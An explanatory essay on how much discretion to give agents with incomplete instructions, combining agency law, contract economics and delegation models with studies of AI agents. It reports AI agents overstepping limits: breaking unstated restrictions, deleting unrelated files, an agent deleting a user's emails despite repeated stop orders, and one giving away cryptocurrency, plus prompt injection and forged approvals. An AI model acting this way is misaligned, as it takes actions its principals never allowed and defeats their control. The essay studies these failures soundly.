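# How Much Discretion to Give an Agent When Instructions Are Incomplete

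## Why instructions run out and what fills the gap

In delegation, one person or body, the principal, has another, the agent, act on its behalf. Letting agents, fund managers and holders of a power of attorney do this work, as do AI systems that can now send email, edit files and spend money. The agent carries out the principal's instructions until something comes up that they don't cover. Lawyers and economists have long asked how much the agent should then decide alone. Builders of AI agents now face the same question, and researchers measure what these agents do when their instructions run out.

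### Principal, agent and authority

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats agency as a relationship of consent, in which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. The agent also has a fiduciary duty to act for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this idea with the computer scientist's notion of an agent. They warn against treating an AI agent as equivalent to a human one, because software can't consent and has no money to pay damages. But they find that lawyers and computer scientists share a problem they call under-specification, which is that nobody can practically list everything an agent may and may not do.

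Authority is what the agent is entitled to do for the principal, and going beyond it is overreach, even if it does no harm. Some of that authority is stated in the instructions. The law also implies authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal wants a document sent by overnight mail, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m., and doesn't name a courier. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. An agent who picks UPS because the post has been unreliable has very likely stayed within authority. An agent who spends $150 has probably overreached and may owe the principal the extra $50.

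Discretion is the set of choices that the principal leaves to the agent's judgment. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined it more narrowly in a 1956 essay that long went unpublished. *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* recounts that he placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule. No rule settles the matter, but the person deciding must still have reasons. An agent who tosses a coin to choose a courier isn't using discretion in Hart's sense, and neither is one who has orders to use FedEx. Even broad discretion has limits, since the law reserves some powers to the principal unless the principal expressly grants them.

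### Four kinds of gap

Suppose Maya is going abroad for six months. She owns a flat with a tenant in it, and she puts an agent in charge with the instructions "keep it let, keep it in repair, spend sensibly". The agent may be someone from a letting office, or an AI system with access to her email and a payment card.

Maya's instructions are incomplete because they don't say what to do in every circumstance that may arise. Forty pages of instructions would cover more but would still be incomplete. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts, and they call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out "residual control". Maya's instructions have several kinds of gaps, which cause different sorts of trouble.

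"Keep it let" is an unclear goal because the agent can't tell which result would count as success. If the tenant leaves in the second month, Maya may want the flat occupied at once, at whatever rent the next applicant offers. Or she may want the most income over the six months, which could mean leaving it empty for three weeks.

Missing facts are a more ordinary problem. The agent may understand exactly what Maya wants and still not know that the boiler is under warranty, or which plumber has the spare keys. Somebody knows these things, and the agent has to find them out.

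An unstated limit is a restriction that the principal has in mind but hasn't mentioned, or has mentioned too loosely to apply, such as Maya's "Spend sensibly." She also hasn't mentioned that her building forbids holiday lets, because she has known it for so long that it didn't occur to her to say it. An agent who filled an empty month with tourists would be keeping the flat let, as she asked, but breaking the building's rules.

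Events nobody foresaw also leave gaps in instructions. Suppose a pipe bursts upstairs, Maya's ceiling comes down, and the neighbour offers £4,000 in cash if the agent signs away any further claim. For the other gaps, the answer already exists in Maya's head or her filing cabinet, and a fuller instruction or a phone call would supply it. But she has no view on the neighbour's offer because she has never thought about one. She has to form a view now, or the agent has to if she can't be reached.

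Researchers who test AI agents have arrived at similar lists. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks and sorted the missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. In its examples, "write the summary" leaves out the audience, "book a reasonable flight" leaves out the budget, and "use the latest dataset" leaves out the location. In Maya's case, inputs and context both come under missing facts.

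The damage from incomplete instructions depends on what is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and other versions in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. They ran every version on five models, each paired with four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its information and operates its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the results for the complete versions and for those with something missing entirely.

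| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Key facts | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, the agents didn't finish most runs, which a principal would notice. Missing facts also raised computation considerably, probably because the agents searched through possible sources. Missing limits raised it about half as much. The agents still finished as often as before, but they broke the unstated limits almost every time, so a principal who looked only at the finished work would think all was well.

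Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools that could open protected information, then judged them against restrictions they hadn't been told about. The 4.7% therefore measures how rarely an agent guesses a limit from the circumstances, and it is weak evidence of disobedience. But Maya has asked her agent to make this kind of guess about holiday lets.

Neither experiment contains a truly unforeseen event, and neither easily could have, because both teams started from a complete task and removed something, so they already knew the right answer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It draws on 44 documented cases of overreach by AI agents and on earlier research to list 14 situations that lead an agent to exceed its authority, including software that has changed since someone wrote the manual and social circumstances that have changed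 while the instruction stayed the same.

### Two proposed remedies

One proposal is to write more precise instructions. The table shows why this is appealing, since stating the limits is the difference between 4.7% and 98.7%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing on a smaller scale with harmless programming requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never went beyond its task when the prompt spelled out its permissions. When the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else, it did so in 17.1% of runs, for instance by deleting unrelated files. The principal can also check afterwards whether the agent kept to a written limit, which nobody can do with a word like "sensibly".

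Qu and colleagues add a reservation that applies to the whole proposal. They think that an agent given a written boundary stops working out where the boundary lies and checks its actions against the text instead. If they are right, a written limit protects little beyond what it names. Maya can forbid holiday lets, but she can only cover things that haven't occurred to her with a general rule, such as a duty to ring her about anything unusual, and then the agent has to judge what is unusual.

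The other proposal is to choose or build an agent with better judgment, one that reads a short instruction as the principal meant it. The law has long relied on this through the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act only for the principal's benefit. As Riedl and Desai read the commentary to the *Restatement*, this duty in theory makes it unnecessary to write a separate rule against each way of cheating. The duty also covers conduct that a precise limit would miss. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who tells an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is well within the limit, but a human agent who made it would have breached the duty of loyalty.

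The prospect of paying for a breach helps enforce the duty on human agents. A letting agent who overspends may have to make up the difference, but an AI system can't. With AI, the second proposal therefore depends much more on the agent's judgment, and the measurements so far aren't reassuring. Zhang and colleagues found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The models that completed the most tasks were no better at staying within their authority. Letting models reason for longer before acting didn't help either, with overreach in 19.3% of runs at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one. Good judgment about authority seems to be distinct from general ability, so it may not improve just because models become more capable.

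### Two kinds of manipulation

Other people can also use gaps in the instructions to influence what the agent does. Manipulation is influence by deception or pressure that leads someone to act against the principal's interests, and it matters a great deal whom the manipulator targets.

A third party may try to manipulate the agent. A builder might show Maya's agent a forged message in which she approves a £9,000 kitchen, or tell a sad story about unpaid wages. With an AI agent, the usual method is prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the agent will read so that it does something its user never asked for. Cruder appeals may also work. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, mentions an OpenAI researcher who says he lost $450,000 when his agent, which had its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, gave all its tokens to a stranger who begged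 for them.

The manipulator may also target the principal instead of the agent. Maya's cousin persuades her that rents are about to collapse, and she writes to her agent: "Let the flat to my cousin's friend for two years at half the current rent." The message is genuine and clear, and Maya is entitled to send it, but following it will cost her a lot of money.

The two cases call for opposite remedies. A firm rule that no works over £500 may go ahead without a call to Maya would stop the builder, however good his story, whereas he could more easily persuade an agent with wide discretion. In the cousin's case, a strictly obedient agent would sign the lease, while one with some discretion might first ask Maya what has changed. Zhang and colleagues tested only deception aimed at the agent, using planted texts and forged approvals. The principal in their simulation has a fixed intention and nobody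 deceives it.

Their results also suggest that much overreach happens without manipulation. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version exposed the agent to a malicious text and the other to some everyday pressure, such as a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with the malicious text and in 23.5% with the everyday pressure. However, the malicious texts were fixed in advance, and a live manipulator who can try again may succeed more often.

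### A clear instruction that failed

The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took orders from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Landymore quotes screenshots Yue posted, in which she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued until she ran to the machine and shut it down. Other users later told her that the software's built-in command is a plain "stop".

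Accounts of the damage vary. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, the agent's message to Yue mentioned hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. All three accounts agree that Yue had told the agent to wait for approval. She called it a "rookie mistake", explaining that she had come to trust the routine after it had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

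Her explanation of the failure is that the instruction got lost. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The real inbox was much bigger than the test one, the window filled up, and the summary apparently kept the job of clearing out email and dropped the order to wait. (The agent later told Yue that it did remember the order. That is weak evidence against her account, since her question had just reminded it.)

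In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation to see whether this could happen. They gave an agent an inbox, asked for suggestions and told it not to act until they approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. The summary left it out in 75 sessions overall, so in 47 the agent lost the instruction but made no unapproved deletions. An owner watching those 47 sessions would have had no warning. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, unapproved deletions fell to 13 sessions, so the reminder helped, but the agent still sometimes broke a clear order it had just been given.

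Limits seem especially easy to lose in this way. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A complete instruction becomes a goal with an unstated limit, the kind of gap that did the least visible damage in Huang and colleagues' work. Nobody had deceived Yue or her agent, and it isn't clear that sharper wording would have survived the summary. Where the instruction is stored may matter more. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of such limits through compaction by copying them out of the conversation and reattaching them afterwards. Yue's agent did roughly the same thing when it wrote her rule about approval into a memory file that compaction doesn't change.

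## Deciding what to write down and what to leave open

Maya left her agent three phrases. She could have written ten pages, and some of the extra sentences would have saved her money, but others would not have been worth the effort. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly in contracts between people or firms, but much of their reasoning also applies to a list of instructions.

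### Why careful people leave gaps

The simplest reason people leave contracts incomplete is that completing them takes effort. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, starts from the time and thought needed to imagine what might happen, design a term for it and work out the term's consequences. To limit that effort, people rely on rules of thumb and leave the contract unfinished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect several other reasons. A court can't check some facts at a reasonable cost, so terms that depend on them are of little use. The parties may expect to know more later and prefer to settle the matter then. One party may also deliberately avoid raising a term because doing so would reveal information. For example, a tenant who asks for a clause about leaving early shows the landlord that she might leave early.

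*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) shows why the gaps may remain even when a lot of money is at stake or writing becomes cheap. In its model, a principal pays to be able to prove that the agent did one thing and not another, first in drafting and later in gathering evidence. Drafting costs, however small, make it best to sort the agent's possible actions into a limited number of broad categories. If a category has width *t*, the gain from splitting it shrinks roughly with *t*³ and the cost with *t*². Halving the width therefore cuts the gain to about an eighth but the cost only to about a quarter, so at some point another split isn't worth making. If the only costs are for evidence, the best contract is complete.

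Corrao and colleagues also find that higher stakes need not lead to finer categories, which would explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts" and "reasonable care". If an AI assistant made drafting almost effortless, Maya's best instructions would probably get longer, but on this account they would still include a few words like "sensibly".

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

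Someone needs the right to fill a gap when it appears. Herbert Simon, in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), compared sales contracts, which fix the exact task and price in advance, with employment contracts, in which the worker takes a wage and lets the employer choose later from an agreed range of tasks. He showed that employment suits both sides when the employer can't yet tell which task will be most useful and the worker doesn't much mind which one the employer picks. Under this arrangement the employer fills the gaps, as Maya does whenever her agent can reach her.

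Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), defined ownership as the right to fill gaps in a contract. No contract can list every use of a flat, so the owner decides on the uses it doesn't mention. Maya's instructions also leave this "residual control" with someone, and who holds it affects what people do beforehand. Suppose her agent could spend £300 worth of time building a list of reliable tenants, which would bring in an extra £500 of rent. If Maya controls the flat, the agent has to bargain with her for a share once the work is done. An even split gives the agent £250, less than the time is worth, so the agent doesn't make the list. But if the agent rents the flat from Maya for a fixed sum and keeps whatever the tenants pay, the list is worth making. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the result, control should go to whoever's unwritten decisions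 have the bigger effect on the joint profit.

Hart and John Moore extended this to many people and many assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They found, for example, that two assets that are useless apart, such as a mine and the only railway that serves it, should have the same owner, since separate owners could each demand better terms by threatening to withhold their asset. Giving control to the wrong person also has drawbacks. An agent who rents the flat for six months has little reason to look after anything that won't break until the seventh.

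In *Satisficing Contracts*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud explain control rights as a result of the effort that thinking takes. Their contracts leave some future matters open and state who will decide them, so that person can put off thinking about them until it is needed. "The agent decides on repairs under £500" is an example. It takes little effort to write and replaces many other instructions, though Maya still has to find the right figure.

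Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected to the whole approach in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argued that two parties who can't describe future events may still be able to foresee how much each of them might gain or lose. If so, they can sign a contract that requires each side to report, after an event, what happened and what it is worth, and that sets penalties to make honest reporting the best policy. Under their assumptions, this works as well as a contract that named every event in advance.

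Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the procedure works only if both parties stick to the penalties, even when both would do better by renegotiating. If they can't commit to that, and the future is complicated enough, the best contract achieves hardly more than no contract. Corrao and colleagues add that, in practice, a court wants evidence of what the agent did, and a principal can't usually prove a breach just by reporting a loss. The objection also holds only if people can at least put a range on their gains and losses. Maya might manage that for a broken boiler, but she has no idea what her claim against the neighbour is worth.

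### Rigid duties and unspecified conduct

Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, derive the form of a contract from the cost of writing it. They distinguish two ways it can be incomplete. Rigidity means the duties don't vary enough with circumstances, as when Maya writes "inspect the flat every month" but doesn't want inspections while the tenant is away. Discretion means the contract leaves some conduct unspecified. For example, "keep it in repair" leaves open which plumber to use.

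Battigalli and Maggi (2000), in *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly*, explain the mechanism with an airport guard. The principal wants the guard to check a passenger's passport if and only if the passenger has a moustache, and to search the bag if and only if it is red. It takes one sentence to describe an event and another to describe an action, and each sentence costs *c*. A conditional clause ("check the passport if the passenger has a moustache") therefore costs 2*c*, and a rigid clause ("check the passport") costs *c*. Leaving a task out of the contract costs nothing, but the guard in this model always prefers the opposite of what the principal wants, so a task without a clause always goes wrong.

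Maya's inspections give a one-off version of the calculation. Suppose writing a sentence takes £7.50 worth of her time, and the tenant is at home four months out of five. The table shows what each instruction is worth, minus the cost of writing it, for different values of getting the inspections right. Those inspection values are net of the agent's own trouble.

| Instruction | How often it is right | Value £8 | Value £20 | Value £60 |
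|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| "Inspect every month" | 80% | −£1.10 | £8.50 | £40.50 |
| "Inspect in months when the tenant is at home" | Always | −£7.00 | £5.00 | £45.00 |

Maya should say nothing about a task worth £8, write a rigid rule for one worth £20 and add the condition for one worth £60. More generally, if the usual circumstances hold with probability *p* > ½, silence is best for values below *c*/*p*, a conditional clause is best for values above *c*/(1 − *p*), and a rigid rule is best in between. In this example the limits are £9.38 and £37.50. Battigalli and Maggi find the same order in their longer model, where they leave a task to discretion if it burdens the agent so much that there is little to gain from enforcing it. Greater uncertainty makes rigid rules wrong more often, so it leads to more conditional clauses and more silence.

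Maya can also write the simple rule now and send an exception whenever one comes up. Each exception takes another sentence, while the condition takes one extra sentence at the start. In Battigalli and Maggi's model, she should therefore write the condition if she expects to send more than one exception, with later ones counting for less. Battigalli and Maggi make the same argument in reply to Maskin and Tirole. Even people who can wait to see what happens before they make a contract are worse off when events take effort to describe, because the alternative is to describe the agent's behaviour repeatedly.

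Sometimes it is best to start with the simple rule and replace it later. Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, use this to explain why supply contracts in the US natural gas industry tended to gain conditional clauses over the years. They also show that the parties can leave some tasks out of the written contract, which tend to be ones the agent doesn't much mind doing, and rely on an informal understanding because each has a valuable relationship to lose. Maya could save some writing this way with a letting office that hopes to keep her business, but it is harder to see what an AI system would lose.

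Assuming that the guard always does the opposite is harsh, and changing that assumption changes the advice. Suppose Maya's agent, left alone, would get the inspections right nine times out of ten. Saying nothing now gets her 90% of the value for free. "Inspect every month" gets her 80% and costs £7.50, so the rule makes a good agent worse if the agent follows it to the letter. The conditional clause adds only the remaining 10%, so it isn't worth its £15 unless the inspections are worth more than £150. Maya can therefore write much less if her agent has better judgment about the particular task.

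### A test for a single clause

Maya should include a clause if the harm from the mistake it prevents, multiplied by the probability of that mistake, outweighs the effort of writing the clause.

Her boiler is under warranty, which the agent doesn't know. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break down and the agent will pay a plumber £400 for a repair that the manufacturer would have done for free. A clause that prevents this is worth 0.20 × £400 = £80. Finding the paperwork and writing the clause takes her £15 of effort, so she writes it. She also imagines bees nesting in the chimney, and the agent paying £1,000 to remove them when the local beekeepers would have come for free. She puts the chance at 0.5%. A clause to prevent this would be worth £5, so she leaves it out. At £15 a clause, the break-even probability is 3.75% for a £400 mistake and 1.5% for a £1,000 one.

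The test must use the probability that the agent will make the mistake, not just the probability of the event. If the boiler has a 20% chance of failing but half of all agents would look for a warranty before paying, the clause is worth £40. Testing each clause alone can also be misleading. Twenty unrelated risks worth £5 each add up to £100, and although none of them justifies its own sentence, "ring me before you spend more than £500" might cover most of them. It may also cover an expense that Maya has never imagined and so can't assign a probability.

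An extra clause can also do harm. In *More is Less* (2013), Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Oliver Hart point out that people often leave events out of contracts even when they could easily foresee and describe them. They attribute this to the parties treating what the contract says about one event as a yardstick for others. Suppose Maya promises the agent £50 for dealing with a boiler breakdown, and then the roof leaks. The agent considers this three times the work and asks for £150, while Maya thinks £50 is generous for any emergency. Without the boiler clause, they might have quickly agreed on an ordinary hourly rate. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find that saying nothing is strictly better if the parties already share an idea of a fair split. This worry matters more with a letting office than with an AI system, which has no fee to haggle over.

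Rewarding either kind of agent for the part of a job that is easy to measure can harm the rest of the work, so it can be right to leave that target out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the point from work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which only some parts can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the creative problem-solving that the scores don't capture, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a bonus for each week that the flat is occupied would encourage Maya's agent to accept the first applicant. An AI developer who rewards a self-driving car heavily for speed may lose considerate driving, which is hard to reward.

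### What law and custom supply

Maya relies on many rules she never wrote down. If her flat is in England, the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 makes her responsible for keeping the heating in repair, even if the tenancy agreement doesn't mention it. Letting agents also don't need to be told not to read the tenant's post.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that people can work with incomplete contracts mainly because of this outside support. In their example, a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her way, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she breaks it she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for each box, with no penalty for breakages, goes straight through the vase. The worker's contract has an implied term about the vase, which she can infer from how other people would judge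 her.

Writing that term into the robot's instructions would only help until the circumstances changed. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions the people around them would condemn, and that count that condemnation against those actions. They don't want developers to build one community's values into a system, which they consider as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

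They wrote this in 2018, and language models have since learned a great deal about human customs from their training text, so an agent built on one is likely to know about vases. However, some of the terms Maya relies on are local. The ban on holiday lets is in her building's rules, and an agent that can't read them won't learn of the ban from general knowledge. It is much easier for her to attach the lease, the building rules and the boiler warranty than to restate them, though she then depends on the agent to read them.

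### Which gaps matter most with AI agents

The clause test depends on how often an agent would go wrong without the clause, and researchers have begun to measure this for AI agents. In the 20,160 runs of AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues tested instructions that left out the goal, the facts or the limits, as well as instructions that stated them unclearly. One unclear version forbade "clearly secret" material but described tools for opening private profiles as resources for the job.

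These figures average the results for the unclear and missing versions. A defective goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Defective limits cut the share of runs that kept within them by 73.0 points, but completion fell by only 2.1 points, so the failure is easy to miss. Defective facts cut completion by about 51 points and increased token use the most. Agents processed about 67,000 more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per run than the 107,000 they processed with complete instructions.

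A badly worded limit was still much better than none. The agents stayed within the limits in 46.6% of runs when the limits were worded unclearly, compared with 4.7% when they weren't stated. This suggests Maya should write down a rough limit straight away rather than wait for the perfect phrase.

The principal could safely leave out more if agents asked about whatever was missing. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, nobody answered when agents asked for clarification. To estimate how much an answer would have helped, they replaced the result of each of these runs with the average that the same model and harness achieved on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the limits were missing, it rose from zero to 3.2%, and compliance rose only from 4.7% to 9.4%. An agent without a goal can tell that it doesn't know what to produce,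 but nothing prompts it to ask about a restriction that nobody has mentioned. These estimates are generous because they assume that the principal's answer supplies everything that was missing.

The harness had a large effect on how often the agents asked. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs with a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may open, then the result they want, and then the inputs.

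Qu and colleagues tested the value of a written limit more directly. They compared 76 pairs of prompts, with and without a block headed "Scope of consent", and found that unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the block was removed. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old settings file with the only copy of the live passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes the passwords.

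The 17.1% figure is for one model, GLM-4.6, running inside Claude Code. Removing the block had a similar effect on two other models there, raising the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But Qu and colleagues had picked the 76 pairs by hand. When they also varied the prompt style, the files and other features at random, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. In another run of the hand-picked prompts without the block, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. It seems safe to conclude that the statement helps, but not that the effect is as large as 17 points.

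The harness made a bigger difference than the statement did. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which is set up to ask before continuing. A principal who can choose the harness may gain more from that choice than from writing more instructions.

Vague wording also weakens any later complaint that the agent overstepped. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether a coding agent went too far, which allows the agent more latitude when it is asked to "fix the build" than when it is asked to "fix this test". By that standard, an agent told to keep Maya's flat in repair could replace a worn carpet, but an agent told to fix the boiler could not.

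Instructions about manner may achieve less than instructions about limits. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and an interview of under ten minutes, in which they named their items and prices and could say how they wanted their agent to bargain. After that, the agents had to manage without consulting them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. (One of them bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which is what can happen when a ten-minute interview leaves out a fact.)

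Some employees wanted their agent to be friendly, and others told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic put the difference at about $1, which could easily be due to chance.

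The quality of the model mattered more. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

The comparison tests instructions less well than it tests models, because the employees chose their own bargaining style but were randomly assigned a model. With so few people, a modest effect of instructions could also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic mentions a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which the way people instructed their agents did affect the results. Still, the employees with the weaker model didn't realise that they were worse off. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point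 scale where 4 is even-handed, while those with the stronger model gave 4.05. A principal who relies on an agent's judgment may therefore need to check it against something other than her own satisfaction, such as the prices that other agents obtained.

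## Choosing how wide the permitted range should be

Maya might let her agent decide on repairs under a set limit, such as £500. That limit sets the agent's permitted range, which is the set of actions it may choose from without asking. If the limit is too low, the agent can't pay for repairs she would want, but if it is too high, the agent can spend more than she would.

Bengt Holmström posed this problem in general form in 1977. A principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more about the circumstances but wants a slightly different result. The agent's bias is the gap between what the agent prefers and what the principal would want with the same information. The principal can't correct it with payments, because she has no practical way to tie a reward to every decision. She can only announce in advance which actions she permits and let the agent choose among them. A letting office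 fits this description quite well. It has seen the damp wall and Maya hasn't, and it tends to prefer more expensive repairs because they bring fewer complaints from the tenant.

### The standard case, step by step

Suppose the right amount to spend on a repair is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. Call this amount *θ* and measure spending on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.3 means £300. Only the agent sees *θ*. If the agent spends *a*, Maya loses (*a* − *θ*)², so overspending is as bad as underspending by the same amount, and an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agent prefers to spend *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If *b* = 0.1, the agent would like to spend £100 more than the right amount on every job.

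If Maya gave the agent full discretion, it would overspend by *b* each time, and she would lose *b*². Or she could fix the amount at £500 for every job, which is right on average but often far too high or too low. Her expected loss would then be the variance of *θ*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Full discretion is better if *b* is below about 0.29.

A ceiling, or upper limit, beats both. Suppose the agent may spend anything up to *k*. If *θ* is below *k* − *b*, the agent spends its favourite amount and Maya loses *b*². If *θ* is higher, the agent spends *k* and she loses (*k* − *θ*)². Weighting each case by its probability gives

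expected loss = (*k* − *b*)*b*² + ∫ (*k* − *θ*)² d*θ*, with the integral running from *k* − *b* to 1,

which simplifies to *kb*² − (2/3)*b*³ + (1 − *k*)³/3. Raising *k* slightly changes this by *b*² − (1 − *k*)² per unit. The change is an improvement until *k* reaches 1 − *b*, and after that it makes things worse. The best ceiling is therefore 1 − *b*, and the expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

When the agent stops at the ceiling, Maya can infer only that the right amount was between 1 − 2*b* and 1. The middle of that range is 1 − *b*, so the ceiling is right on average in the cases where the agent reaches it. She needs no lower limit because this agent never wants to spend too little.

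| Bias *b* | Best ceiling | Jobs that reach the ceiling | Loss with the ceiling | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £900 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | £750 | 50% | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | £600 | 80% | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | £500 | 100% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At *b* = 0.5 the agent has no discretion and spends £500 on every job, whatever it finds. For a well-aligned agent, the exact ceiling matters much less than the decision to give discretion. With *b* = 0.1, discretion without any ceiling removes 88% of the loss from a fixed amount, and adding the ceiling reduces the remaining loss by 13%. With *b* = 0.4, full discretion is much worse than a fixed £500, and even the best ceiling reduces the loss from the fixed amount by only about 10%.

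Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that no other fixed set of permitted amounts does better. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that adding chance to the rule doesn't help either. If Maya made the budget unpredictable whenever the reported figure was high, she might hold down spending on small jobs, but she would lose more than she saved because the budgets for jobs that really are bigger would be unpredictable too.

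### Floors, gaps and other shapes

An agent who tends to spend too little needs a floor instead of a ceiling. In both cases the permitted range is a single interval.

Forbidding amounts in the middle of the range usually makes the outcome worse. Suppose the agent wants to spend £100 more than Maya would like on each job, and she bans anything between £400 and £600. When the agent wants to spend £450 it spends £400, and when it wants to spend £550 it spends £600. These shifts cancel on average, so the agent still overspends by an average of £100, but the errors vary more. This hurts anyone who minds large errors more than small ones. Measured in squared pounds, Maya's average loss on those jobs rises from 10,000 to about 13,300. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, uses this effect to explain why a range without gaps is best in the standard case.

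The result doesn't depend on every amount being equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) gives general conditions under which an interval is best and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell (2013) extended the conditions to a wider class of preferences. For an agent with a constant bias, Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from bias* (2024) uses an easily checked version, which requires that higher values of *θ* don't become rare too quickly. If the likelihood of a repair cost falls by about 63% with each extra £300, any bias under £300 meets this condition.

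An agent who barely reacts to the circumstances can be an exception. If the letting office wants to spend about the same on a dripping tap as on a rotten floor, Maya may do better to permit only two amounts, one low and one high, to force the office to distinguish between the two repairs.

So far the agent has known *θ* from the start. If the agent has to find it out, leaving a gap in the permitted range can help. An agent who hasn't inspected the roof will pick a safe middling sum, say £600. If Maya forbids everything from £450 to £750, guessing becomes unattractive and an inspection more worthwhile. Ball and Gao find that if the bias is small, the best rule has a ceiling and a gap around the uninformed agent's favourite choice. If the bias is large, an interval without a gap can be best again. They also show that a principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. An unbiased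 agent who learns nothing would choose what the principal would choose in the same position, so forbidding that choice hurts them both. A biased agent's favourite guess differs from the principal's, so she can penalise the agent for staying uninformed with less harm to herself.

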